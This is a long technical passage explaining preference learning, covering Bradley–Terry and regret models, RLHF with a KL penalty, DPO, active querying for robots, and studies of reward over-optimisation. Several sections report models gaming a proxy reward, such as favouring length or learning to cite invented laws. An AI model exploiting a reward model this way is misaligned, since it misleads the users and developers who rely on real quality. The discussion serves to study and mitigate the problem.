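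The missing zero can also reverse a robot's behaviour. Suppose the true reward is −1 for each second that the robot carries the cup, so it should deliver the cup quickly. A reward model that learned from clips of equal length could just as well assign +1 per second, since adding 2 to every second changes both totals equally. The robot would then get more reward the longer it held the cup, and the best policy would be never to deliver it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proved that choices cannot rule out such a shift if they depend only on summed reward. In their experiments with tasks that could end early, the standard method failed badly until they added a fix. Researchers often avoid the problem by making every run the same length. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, avoid it by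 training the policy directly on the choices. The probabilities of the policy's actions must add up to 1, so an arbitrary constant cannot be added.

Perfectly consistent choices also don't show how much better one result is than another. Consider an example from Knox and colleagues, adapted here to a robot. A safe route is worth 0, and a shortcut has an even chance of ending well or badly, with a bad ending worth −10. If a good ending is worth 11, the shortcut has an average reward of 0.5, so the robot should take it. If a good ending is worth 9, the average is −0.5 and the robot should take the safe route. But in both cases, someone who compares the outcomes without making mistakes will prefer a good ending to the safe route, and the safe route to a bad ending. Under the Bradley–Terry model, occasional mistakes reveal the size of the difference.

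The choices may also fail to show why the user preferred an option. Suppose the tenant chooses a short letter that cites the right law over a long one that doesn't. The tenant may want correct law or may want short letters. If both hypotheses predict this choice with probability 0.8, Bayes' rule leaves the odds between them unchanged, even after a hundred similar pairs. To distinguish them, the chatbot needs a pair in which only the longer letter cites the right law.

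Large datasets have the same problem if a useful quality and an irrelevant one tend to occur together. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that reward models often learn to favour length itself, because longer answers are more likely to contain what the annotator wanted. Liu and colleagues reduced this effect in their benchmark by comparing only reports whose lengths differed by at most about 10%. With a single user, the system can ask for the reason behind a choice. Bıyık's group developed questions about particular attributes, such as whether the user would like the robot to move faster or slower, and found that people then needed fewer interactions to teach the robot.

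### Whether people judge the total reward

The standard model for robots assumes that people compare the total reward within each clip. Knox and colleagues argue that people instead judge regret, meaning how far a behaviour falls short of the best one available. When each action has a predictable effect, the regret of a clip τ is

$$\text{regret}(\tau) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

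Here V* is the highest total reward that anyone could still earn from a given state. The term in brackets is the reward the robot earned in the clip plus V* for the state where the clip ends.

Suppose again that each second has a reward of −1, and the robot is five seconds from the table, so V* is −5. In one clip it moves towards the table for two seconds, and in the other it moves away for two seconds. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts an even split. But the first clip ends three seconds from the table and has zero regret, while the second ends seven seconds away and has a regret of 4. If regret replaces summed reward in the Bradley–Terry formula, the model predicts that 98% of people will choose the first clip, which seems much closer to what people would do. Knox and colleagues give a more dramatic example of the problem with summed reward, in which a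 car that is about to hit a wall gets a higher total than one that has just escaped with a scrape, because the crash has not happened yet.

The researchers tested the idea with a simple delivery game. Participants learned what each move was worth in dollars and then compared short clips of a van on a 10-by-10 grid. Excluding people who had not understood the task left 1,812 choices from 50 participants. The average loss on held-out choices was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the choice the person actually made. The regret model did better than summed reward but still left much of what people chose unexplained.

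With about 18 to 90 choices, the regret model led to a nearly perfect policy more often than the summed-reward model, but with 180 or more, both always did. However, the researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward model, and without these its policies were worse than acting at random.

The regret model has its own weaknesses. It assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, but an owner who knows little about the robot may not be able to. It also requires the algorithm to estimate the best possible future from every state, which is difficult outside a small grid. Finally, the participants had learned the true rewards in advance, whereas the owner of a cup-carrying robot is not told how much a second of delay should count.

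A later paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), explains why the standard method often works even if people do judge options by regret. In that case, the network learns how much worse each action is than the best one in the same state. The best action gets 0 and every other action gets a negative number. If the robot treats these numbers as rewards, its total can't exceed 0, and it gets 0 only by always taking a best action, so the mistaken interpretation still leads to the right policy. However, if estimation errors give a small positive reward to a path that returns to its starting point, the robot may keep repeating the loop to collect it.

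For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the disagreement mostly disappears. Both of the tenant's letters start from the same request, so V* at the start is the same for both, and if the interaction ends with the letter, no future reward follows. The difference in regret then equals the difference in reward. The two models can diverge in longer conversations, where a clarifying question is a poor answer to a request for a letter but may lead to a much better letter in the next turn. A reward model that scores only the current reply scores the question correctly only if the people choosing already consider what will happen next.

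How people choose also depends on how the system asks. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used a similar delivery game but tried to make people's choices fit the model. When the interface displayed each clip's total reward or its regret, participants' choices moved towards what that measure favoured, without their being told to use it. Training people to judge by one of the two measures also had this effect within the same game. When participants moved to a new game, those trained on total reward continued to use it, but regret training no longer had a measurable effect, perhaps because the training had tired them. Changing the wording of the question had less consistent effects, but it is the most practical option for a product whose users have not agreed to training.

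### Disagreement and systematic bias

Bradley–Terry gives each option a single reward, which can fail when a company pools several people's choices. Swamy and colleagues use the model for most of their analysis but call it unreasonable for pooled data. Suppose one member of a household ranks three routes A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle. The model fits best when all three routes have equal rewards, which predicts an even split on each pair when the real split is two to one.

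Such disagreement is common. In one dataset that Wang and colleagues examined, annotators took opposite sides on 46% of pairs. Wang and colleagues' reward model outputs a range of possible rewards instead of one number, and the range shows which comparisons are uncertain. When they left out the 30% of pairs where the model was least certain, its accuracy on one test of helpfulness rose from 81% to 88%. This approach is useful if a person can decide the pairs that were left out.

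Even one person's choices can depart systematically from the Bradley–Terry model, which treats mistakes as random noise. Random mistakes should average out over many choices, but a consistent bias does not. Bıyık's group has therefore also used cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people give too much weight to small probabilities and feel losses more strongly than equal gains. For example, an owner may treat a 1% chance of a spill as if it were 5%. A robot that assumes the owner weighs the risk accurately would conclude that they mind spills about five times as much as they really do, and would take long detours to avoid them. If every comparison involves the same 1% risk, the robot cannot tell from the choices alone whether the owner gives the risk too much weight or has a very valuable carpet.

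## How a reward model changes the system's behaviour

A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, such as letters about broken heating, but the scores change the chatbot's behaviour only if a developer uses them. The developer can either train the policy (the model that writes the answers) on the scores or use them to pick among its answers. RLHF trains the policy to score highly without moving too far from its starting behaviour.

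### The objective and its penalty

For a given prompt, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the answers y that the new policy gives. The second is the KL penalty. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_old(y)) over the new policy's answers. It is zero if the two policies match, and it grows as the new one favours answers that the old one rarely gave. The developer chooses β, which sets the price of departing from the old policy. (This β has nothing to do with the one that measured how reliably an expert picks good trajectories.)

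*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those it learned from, and without the penalty the policy may give the same high-scoring answer every time.

The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a short derivation that treats each answer's probability as a variable and sets the derivative of the objective to zero. This gives log π(y) = log π_old(y) + r(y)/β + constant. Training therefore multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

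Suppose that before training, the chatbot is equally likely to write letter A or letter B, and A's reward is higher by 1. With β = 1, the trained chatbot writes A 73% of the time. With β = 0.2, the reward difference divided by β is 5, so the odds of A are e^5, or about 148 to 1, and the chatbot writes A 99.3% of the time.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 1 means that people choose A 73% of the time. At β = 1, the chatbot writes each letter about as often as people prefer it. At β = 0.2, it almost always writes A, although the preference for A is mild. This may suit a single owner who slightly prefers a level cup and would like one every time. But if the choices came from many tenants, the 27% that went to B have almost no effect on what anyone receives.

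The old policy matters as much as the reward. If it writes an excellent letter once in 10,000 attempts, the letter's reward must exceed that of the alternatives by about 9.2β for the new policy to write it half the time. A letter with zero probability under the old policy stays at zero whatever its reward, so the policy would have to learn it from a demonstration.

The reward scale's lack of a zero point doesn't matter for this calculation, because adding 10 to every answer's reward changes Z but not the probabilities. However, if every letter the chatbot can write cites a law that doesn't exist, training will still push it towards the highest-scoring one.

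According to the formula, two answers with equal rewards should keep their old proportions, but in real training they don't always do so. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests with very simple models that predict each symbol from the one before it. With β = 0.02, 99.6% of their outputs were valid on average, but their variety collapsed. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this kind of collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty counteracts only if the developer tunes it carefully.

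### Sampling, scoring and updating

Nobody can compute the exact solution for text, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) notes that LLaMA chooses each token from a vocabulary of 32,000. The number of possible 300-token letters therefore has more than 1,300 digits.

RLHF approximates the solution by trial and error. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, say eight, and the reward model scores each one. The training algorithm subtracts β log(π(y)/π_old(y)) from each score to apply the KL penalty. In one common version, it then compares each result with the average of the eight, slightly raising the probability of tokens in above-average answers and lowering it for tokens in below-average ones. The updated policy then answers new prompts, and the cycle repeats, often thousands of times. Training takes many samples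 because the reward usually arrives only after the last token, so a clumsy opening sentence in a good letter gets as much credit as the sentence that set the deadline until other samples separate their effects.

A developer can also use the reward model without training the policy further. In best-of-N selection, a chatbot asked to write a letter for a tenant drafts N versions and shows the tenant only the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the policy's weights, so a company could keep one policy and use a different reward model for each user, but the chatbot must generate N answers for every request.

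Best-of-N can also turn a mild preference into uniform behaviour. In the example with two letters, the tenant sees A unless all N drafts are B, so A appears 94% of the time with four drafts and 99.6% with eight, however small the reward gap. The KL divergence from the original policy is usually given as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for 16 drafts and 5.9 for 1,000.

### Training on the choices directly

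Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts by rearranging the exact solution to give the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Letters A and B answer the same prompt, so β log Z is the same for both and cancels. What remains is a prediction of the tenant's choice that depends only on the new and old policies, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that prediction:

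$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{\text{chosen}})} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{\text{rejected}})}\right)$$

This loss has the same form as the reward model's, but uses the policy's own probabilities in place of the scores. Training raises the probability of the chosen letter and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger updates for pairs where the current policy implies the wrong choice. When Rafailov and colleagues removed that weighting, the model could degenerate.

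At the start the two policies are identical, so the prediction is 50% and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, a prediction of 73% requires the odds of A over B to rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Because a letter's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, this requires raising the probability of each of A's 300 tokens by an average of only 3.4%.

DPO needs no new samples during training, so it is simpler than the full RLHF loop and takes less compute. In the original tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, it matched or outperformed RLHF at controlling the sentiment of text, summarising and answering single questions.

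*Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) developed a similar shortcut for robots. The usual approach can train a reward model, a policy and up to two other neural networks that estimate future reward, and errors in the reward model spread to the others. The new method drops the reward model and calculates each action's reward from the estimates of future reward before and after it. On benchmarks with real human choices, it was competitive with much more complex reward models. Because comparisons don't set a zero point for reward, the estimates can keep rising without changing any predicted choice, so the method penalises large rewards. For tasks with only one step, it is equivalent to DPO.

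### When a higher score means a worse answer

A reward model approximates what people want, so training can keep raising its score after real quality has begun to fall, which is called over-optimisation. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the typical signs as long, confident answers that are no more helpful, and rare tokens that happen to score well. The training run still appears to be going well because the reward keeps rising.

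Measuring the decline with people would take a huge number of judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model instead. They treated InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimised a policy against each proxy. Because the true standard was a program, they could measure quality against it at every stage.

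The proxy's score kept climbing, while the true score rose, levelled off and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the true score R:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Here a is the early gain and b is how quickly that gain erodes. If a were 1 and b were 0.2, best-of-N would peak at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 drafts. Beyond that, more drafts would make the answers worse. Halving b would double the height of the peak, and b shrank as the proxies grew larger. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using runs of up to 1,000 drafts, and it also predicted the results for up to 60,000.

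Two kinds of error contribute to the gap between the scores. If the proxy's score is the true reward plus random noise, the highest-scoring answers are partly lucky, so quality rises, but by less than the scores suggest. Such noise doesn't explain the fall in quality. Gao and colleagues think this happens because the policy starts producing kinds of answers that were absent from the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy that has learned to favour length may keep rewarding longer answers after the extra length has stopped helping.

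The KL penalty gave less protection than intended. At a given distance from the old policy, runs with and without the penalty reached the same true score, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. More data helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance.

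These experiments are now old, and they used GPT-3 models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter standard and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They asked how far a policy should move, given the number of comparisons M behind its reward model. In their theory, the largest possible gain grows roughly as

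$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Their experiments varied M from 600 to 300,000, and the peak gain closely followed a straight line in √log M, even after they made the labels noisy enough to reverse a third of them. Over that range, √log M rises by only 40%. The theory also says that K should grow in line with log M, so 500 times as many comparisons justify roughly twice as much KL. The few dozen choices that one tenant might make justify very little. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-N and a mathematical reweighting of sampled answers, so they have yet to confirm the law with human choices or a fully trained policy.

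Leaving out the reward model does not prevent over-optimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models of three sizes to summarise text with DPO and two related methods, and used GPT-4 to judge the results (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024). Quality rose and then fell as the models moved away from the starting policy. In the runs with the weakest constraint, it peaked after a quarter of the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once.

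Developers can't tell from held-out accuracy when to stop training. In *Ultra-DPO* (2026), a model trained with DPO became steadily better at predicting choices in unseen pairs, while its answers improved and then got worse. An RLHF run on the same dataset showed no such decline over the range tested. Developers therefore have to test fresh answers from the policy, and a company that trains on its users' reactions has to run those tests on live traffic.

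### Refreshing the reward model

If the reward model fails because the policy's new answers differ too much from the reward model's training data, people can judge those answers and the developer can retrain the reward model on the judgements. The formula from Gao and colleagues predicts that splitting the same total distance into k rounds adds b·d·log k to the true score, so going from one round to four should help as much as going from four to sixteen. Repeated collection also works for DPO. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) reviews earlier work and finds much stronger results when developers collect new pairs from the updated model in each round than when they use one fixed set.

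Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how much expert time such refreshing could save. They trained Qwen3-8B to write 1,000-word stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for AI safety experiments. A stronger Claude model stood in for the expert, critiquing each piece and scoring it out of 100. A copy of the weaker model did the routine grading.

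The researchers trained the policy against the grader for a few hundred steps, collected expert critiques of the policy's latest work, updated the grader and repeated the cycle. In some versions they checked the expert's score regularly and stopped training if it dropped, because a policy that has over-optimised is hard to repair. For comparison, they also trained each policy directly on the expert's own scores. This took up to about 100,000 scores and raised the expert's score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. The table shows how much of that improvement each method that used less expert feedback achieved.

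| How the grader learned | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No expert feedback | 8% | 39% |
| Scoring guide rewritten from critiques | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert reviews | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on fewer critiques | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on more critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

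Changing the grader's instructions took little effort, but for the plans it worked no better than leaving the grader unchanged. Fine-tuning worked much better, and the critiques mattered more than the scores. A grader trained on critiques alone did as well as one trained on both, while a grader trained on scores alone led to over-optimisation within 200 steps in every round, even with the largest amount of data. A preference comparison contains even less information than a score out of 100, although Ye and Benton did not test comparisons.

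They also restarted the story-writing policy's training with graders saved from different rounds. The policy reached the full improvement with the second- and third-round graders, but not with the first-round grader, which was trained only on the original model's stories. This suggests that feedback on the policy's newer stories was important, but the later graders were also trained on more stories in total, so the test does not separate the two possible causes.

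Even with these savings, an expert would have a lot of work to do. The smallest fine-tuning run for stories began with 3,000 critiques, which would take a person 500 hours at ten minutes each. A human expert might also be less consistent than a language model. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice.

### Why two stages can beat one

In a comparison by Swamy and colleagues, RLHF gave better results than DPO, even though both methods can learn from the same preference data. A reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the data that trained it, and the new answers generated during RLHF add no such information if the reward model does all the scoring.

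It has been proved that, under ideal conditions, learning a reward model and then optimising a policy against it (with a bonus for varied answers) gives the same policy as training on the choices directly. Any policy defines a reward function, which is the sum of the log probabilities it gives to an answer's tokens. The proof assumes that the reward model can represent exactly the set of reward functions that the available policies define, and that training always finds the best solution. The result holds for any number of comparisons. The version with a KL penalty also requires that the network can represent the best possible policy.

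They then matched these conditions as closely as they could on a real task, summarising Reddit posts. The policy and the reward model started from the same network and learned from the same human choices. The one-stage method applied the DPO loss to those choices. The two-stage method had the policy write 25 new summaries of each post, ranked them with the reward model, and applied the same loss to the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage method's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, whether it used all the human data or only a fraction. It could also improve a policy that had already finished DPO, without any new human choices.

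Swamy and colleagues then tested other explanations for the two-stage method's advantage. Both methods used the same penalty for moving away from the old policy, which counts against the idea that the two-stage method stays closer to it. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the result, so extra samples probably don't help by making the search for a good policy easier. The second stage still helped when all the training summaries came from a single model, so its benefit doesn't seem to depend on reward models making better use of varied data. Reward models did cope better with unfamiliar summaries, but they were also better at predicting choices between familiar ones, so this could not be the whole explanation.

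The explanation that has not been ruled out is that judging can be simpler to learn than producing. In a maze, for example, a model can judge a route by checking only that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to produce a route it has to know which way to turn at every junction. If a network needs fewer examples to learn simple rules, it can learn a good judge from a limited set of choices. Reinforcement learning then restricts the search to policies that are best according to some simple judge, while DPO searches among all policies. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

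If this explanation is right, the advantage should also disappear in certain cases, and Swamy and colleagues tested two of them. In the first, the system wrote two-word summaries, which are hardly more complex to write than to judge, and the second stage added at most about one percentage point. In the second, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a formula that rewards a summary for containing the words of a particular human-written summary in the same order. A judge would have to know that summary, and a writer who knew it could copy it, so judging is no simpler than writing. The second stage brought no improvement in this case. The advantage should also disappear with unlimited data, because the choices would then show the policy what to do in every situation, but their dataset was too small to test this.

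A few good tests support this explanation, but they used small models on variants of one task, so it has not been established in general. Training in two stages is also not always better. In *Ultra-DPO*, DPO gave better answers than RLHF at the same small KL divergence, before DPO's answers began to get worse. DPO is simpler and may be enough for slight adjustments to a chatbot.

A rule can also be easy to learn but wrong. If tenants tend to choose letters that cite a law and seldom check whether the law exists, "prefer letters that cite a law" is a simple rule that predicts their choices well. The two-stage method would learn this rule quickly and then train the chatbot to write letters full of citations, including invented ones.

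## Choosing which options to show the user

A chatbot's reward model can learn from hundreds of thousands of comparisons because many people share the work. The owner of a cup-carrying robot teaches it alone and may answer only ten or twenty questions before losing patience. Showing random pairs of routes would waste many of those answers. With active querying, the robot chooses the pair that should reveal the most about the owner's preferences.

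### What an answer is worth

The usual measure is expected information gain, the mutual information between the user's answer and the unknown reward weights w. This is how much the robot can expect the answer to reduce its uncertainty about w. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, write it for a question Q with answer q as

$$I(q; w \mid Q) = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H(q \mid w, Q)\big]$$

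H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has 0. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the user will choose. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the user's weights, since people sometimes choose the option they like less. The best questions are therefore ones the user can answer easily but whose answers are hard for the robot to predict.

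Returning to the slow, level route A and the quick, tilting route B, suppose the owner is equally likely to care mostly about spills or mostly about speed. If the owner would choose A with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, the overall probability of A is 50%, so the first term is 1 bit. In either case, 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the choice remain, so the answer is expected to provide 0.53 bits of information about which priority the owner has.

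If route A is both quicker and more level, both hypotheses might give it a probability of 0.9. Both terms are then 0.47 bits, and the robot learns nothing from the answer because it already knew what the owner would probably say. If the two routes look the same to the owner, both hypotheses give a probability of 0.5 and both terms are 1 bit. The robot again learns nothing, because the owner can only guess.

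### Asking, updating and stopping

In their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues generated 500,000 candidate pairs of robot motions from random actions. The algorithm samples possible reward weights from its current belief, which may start from a demonstration. For every pair, it calculates how likely the user would be to give each answer under each sampled set of weights, and uses these probabilities to estimate the information gain. It shows the user the pair with the highest estimate, updates its belief with Bayes' rule after the user answers, and then scores the pairs again.

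This procedure looks only one question ahead because finding the best sequence of questions is too hard to compute in general. The 2019 paper gave a guarantee that this approach would be nearly as good as the best sequence. However, Bıyık says in his doctoral thesis, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), that information gain has no such guarantee because it lacks a mathematical property needed when each question depends on earlier answers.

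The robot should stop asking when another answer is not worth the user's effort. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for that effort from each question's information gain and stop when the result is negative for every question. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 bits per question and the robot can keep asking questions like the first one above. The first answer provides 0.53 bits. If the owner chooses A, the robot becomes 90% sure that spills matter most, and a second answer would provide 0.21 bits. If the owner chooses A again, a third would provide only 0.03 bits, so the robot stops. If the second answer is B, the robot is as uncertain as it was at the start and should keep asking. Someone still has to set the penalty by deciding how many bits a minute of the owner's time is worth.

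Bıyık and colleagues proved that this stopping rule is optimal, but their proof adds up the value of later questions as if the robot had chosen them in advance. In practice, the rule can stop too early. With a penalty of 0.22 bits per question, the robot would stop after the first answer because the second question is worth only 0.21 bits. But there is an 18% chance that the second answer would contradict the first, in which case a third question would be worth 0.53 bits. Asking the second question, and a third only if the first two answers conflict, would on average gain more information than the penalties subtract.

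### Volume removal and the tenfold saving

The main earlier method, volume removal, treats all the possible reward weights as a region. Each answer makes part of that region less plausible, and the method picks the question that should remove the most. In practice, it looks for pairs where the robot's model gives both answers the same chance. It gives the same score, 0.5, to the useful question above and to the one where the owner can only guess.

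Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing the same motion twice gets the highest possible volume-removal score. In their example, a robot starts with no information about which speed its user prefers between 0 and 10 metres per second. Volume removal selects 4.9 and 5.1 for the user to compare because the answer would split the range in half, but nobody can reliably choose between speeds that close. The method worked in earlier studies only because the search usually settled on another pair before finding two identical motions, which score highest but reveal nothing about the user's preference.

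Information gain learned the weights faster than volume removal on all four simulated tasks, which included driving a car and reaching past obstacles with a robot arm. Each task used 100 random sets of true weights, and simulated users answered according to these weights with some noise. The simulated users also made about three mistakes per run with information gain, compared with five or six with volume removal.

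They then tested the methods on people, 15 with the driving and object-throwing simulations and 12 with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method, in random order, without knowing which method each question came from. People found the information-gain questions easier. In the two simulations, they also preferred the final motion the robot learned from their answers to those questions.

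Bıyık later described information gain as ten times more data-efficient than "the baselines at that time, e.g., volume removal". The evidence on learning speed comes from the simulations, where the reward was a weighted sum of a few known features and the users made mistakes in the way the algorithm assumed. The tests with people measured how easy the questions were and how good the results seemed, not how many answers each method needed. The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. Volume removal is easy to beat because it sometimes asks people to compare identical motions, and in the simulations even random questions led to only slightly more mistakes than information gain.

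### Batches and waiting time

Searching for a good comparison takes time. In a study in his thesis, Bıyık had 15 people each teach a real robot arm with one demonstration and 15 comparisons chosen by volume removal. Each comparison took about 45 seconds to generate, so each person waited about 11 minutes in total, and several complained about the wait.

The robot can save time by choosing a batch of questions at once. But the ten highest-scoring questions may be nearly identical, so the batch also needs variety. One simple method repeatedly finds the two most similar questions and drops the lower-scoring one until ten remain. Another uses a determinantal point process, a probability model that favours sets whose members are high-scoring and different from one another. The robot learned fastest with this method in most of Bıyık's simulations, but the method was a little slower to compute and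 needed tuning.

Across five simulated tasks, generating questions one at a time took an average of 79 to 189 seconds per question, while generating them in batches of ten took 4 to 11 seconds per question. The batch methods were faster partly because they chose from 500,000 ready-made pairs of motions, while the single-question method designed new motions each time.

Batches also have a disadvantage for a single user, because the robot cannot use the first answer in a batch to choose the second question. If the owner answers only twenty questions, batches of ten give the robot just one chance to adjust its questions. Smaller batches, or a list of candidates prepared in advance, may suit a home better.

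### Richer answers

The robot can also learn more from each question if the user can say more than "A" or "B". The simplest addition is an "about equal" button. Bıyık and colleagues model it with a number δ, the smallest difference in reward that a person can notice:

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(\delta + r_B - r_A)}$$

The formula for choosing B swaps the two rewards, and "about equal" gets the remaining probability. With δ = 1 and equal rewards, people press the "about equal" button 46% of the time and choose each option 27% of the time. If A's reward is 3 higher, they choose A 88% of the time and press the button 10% of the time. The robot can therefore infer from a press that the rewards are probably close, whereas a forced choice would have been a guess. In the simulations, adding the button cut mistakes per run from about three to between one and two.

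A slider lets the user show how strongly they prefer one option to another. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features and the user makes no mistakes. Choosing option A over option B shows only that A has the higher reward, which leaves many possible weights. An intermediate slider position gives an equation that the weights must satisfy, which rules out far more of them. Real people are unlikely to place a slider that precisely, so the gain is smaller in practice.

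Rankings also carry more information than single choices. There are 24 ways to order four routes, so a ranking conveys at most 4.6 bits. However, the user has to watch all four routes. The standard model treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the user picks the best route, then the best of the rest, and so on. Bıyık used rankings to learn several reward functions at once from a group of people, without knowing who gave which answer. This could help in a household whose members disagree.

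Questions about named attributes, such as speed, work only if someone has listed those attributes first. Comparative language lets users choose the attribute themselves. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed people one motion at a time and asked for a comment such as "move farther from the stove".

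The system represents motions and sentences as lists of numbers in a shared space. It adds the numbers for the user's comment to those for the motion, which gives an imaginary, improved motion, and treats this as the user's preferred option. It also assumes the user mentioned what mattered most, so it ranks this improvement above those that other comments would have produced.

Ten people taught a real robot arm to pick up a spoon without hitting a pan, using 20 comments in one session and 20 comparisons in another. Their average survey scores were 23.9% higher for comments, and each comment took 11.3% less time than a comparison, even though people had to type it. However, eight people were satisfied with the convenience of comparisons, and only six with that of comments. The system also needed data prepared in advance, including 321 recorded motions and about 500 sentences, and could only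 handle comments about objects in that data.

In another study with ten people, Hirota and colleagues tested whether choosing the motions by information gain worked better than choosing them at random. Ratings were slightly higher with information gain, but the difference was not statistically significant. The robot had only 32 motions to choose from and showed 20, so both methods selected many of the same motions. The test therefore gives little evidence about how well active querying would work with a larger set.

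### Judging each quality separately

A robot that serves toast with a spatula and drops it may be more hygienic than one that uses its gripper, but less successful. People asked which is better overall have to weigh hygiene against success themselves, and they may do so differently each time. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) instead asked annotators to compare two videos on several qualities, such as speed, hygiene and how well the toast sat on the plate.

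A single reward model learns from all these judgements. It takes a video and the name of a quality as text, and scores the video on that quality. The researchers then train the policy to copy every recorded run, good or bad, with the run's scores included in the instruction. The policy learns which movements go with which scores, so people can later ask for high scores on the qualities they want, and change that request without retraining the robot.

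The researchers tested this on four real tasks, running each method 20 times per task. One alternative used the same training method but with a single overall choice for each pair of videos. Another copied the original demonstrations and any successful runs. The table shows the success rates.

| Task | Separate qualities | One overall choice | Copying successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a table | 94% | 77% | 65% |
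| Put toast on a plate | 70% | 10% | 30% |
| Fold shorts | 55% | 30% | 25% |
| Put a cube in a requested bowl | 81% | 19% | 29% |
| Average | 75% | 34% | 37% |

The cube task favoured the new method, because an overall choice gives the policy no information about which of the three bowls someone will request. Without that task, the averages are 73%, 39% and 40%, so its advantage is still large.

More data does not seem to explain the result. For the toast task, annotators made about 1,480 separate judgements on 295 pairs of videos, and the overall-choice method received 1,492 choices. Torne and colleagues estimate that each separate judgement was about 1.85 times faster, because annotators watched a pair once and then answered several questions about it. A pair with five judgements would take about 2.7 times as long as one overall choice. For the shorts, matching the number of judgements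 would have cost too much, so the overall-choice method received fewer choices, although the researchers spent more time collecting them.

The method could also combine qualities in new ways. In a simulation, some demonstrations of placing a nut on the left peg were fast and others were slow, but all the demonstrations for the right peg were slow. The trained policy placed the nut on the right peg faster than any demonstration had.

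The study was "freeform" only in the toast task, where annotators named the qualities themselves and used 41 different labels. The researchers fixed the list in advance for the other three tasks. The results are therefore better evidence for asking about qualities separately than for letting people choose their own words. The method needed between 239 and 325 pairs of videos per task, far more than one owner would compare. It did not choose pairs by information gain, and nobody has shown how much doing so would reduce that number.

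### Where good questions stop helping

Active querying can only choose from the candidates it has. If every candidate route passes equally close to the laptop, comparing them can't reveal how much the owner worries about it. Random actions are a poor source of candidates because most produce uninteresting motions. In Bıyık's driving simulation, for example, they mostly made the car move slightly back and forth.

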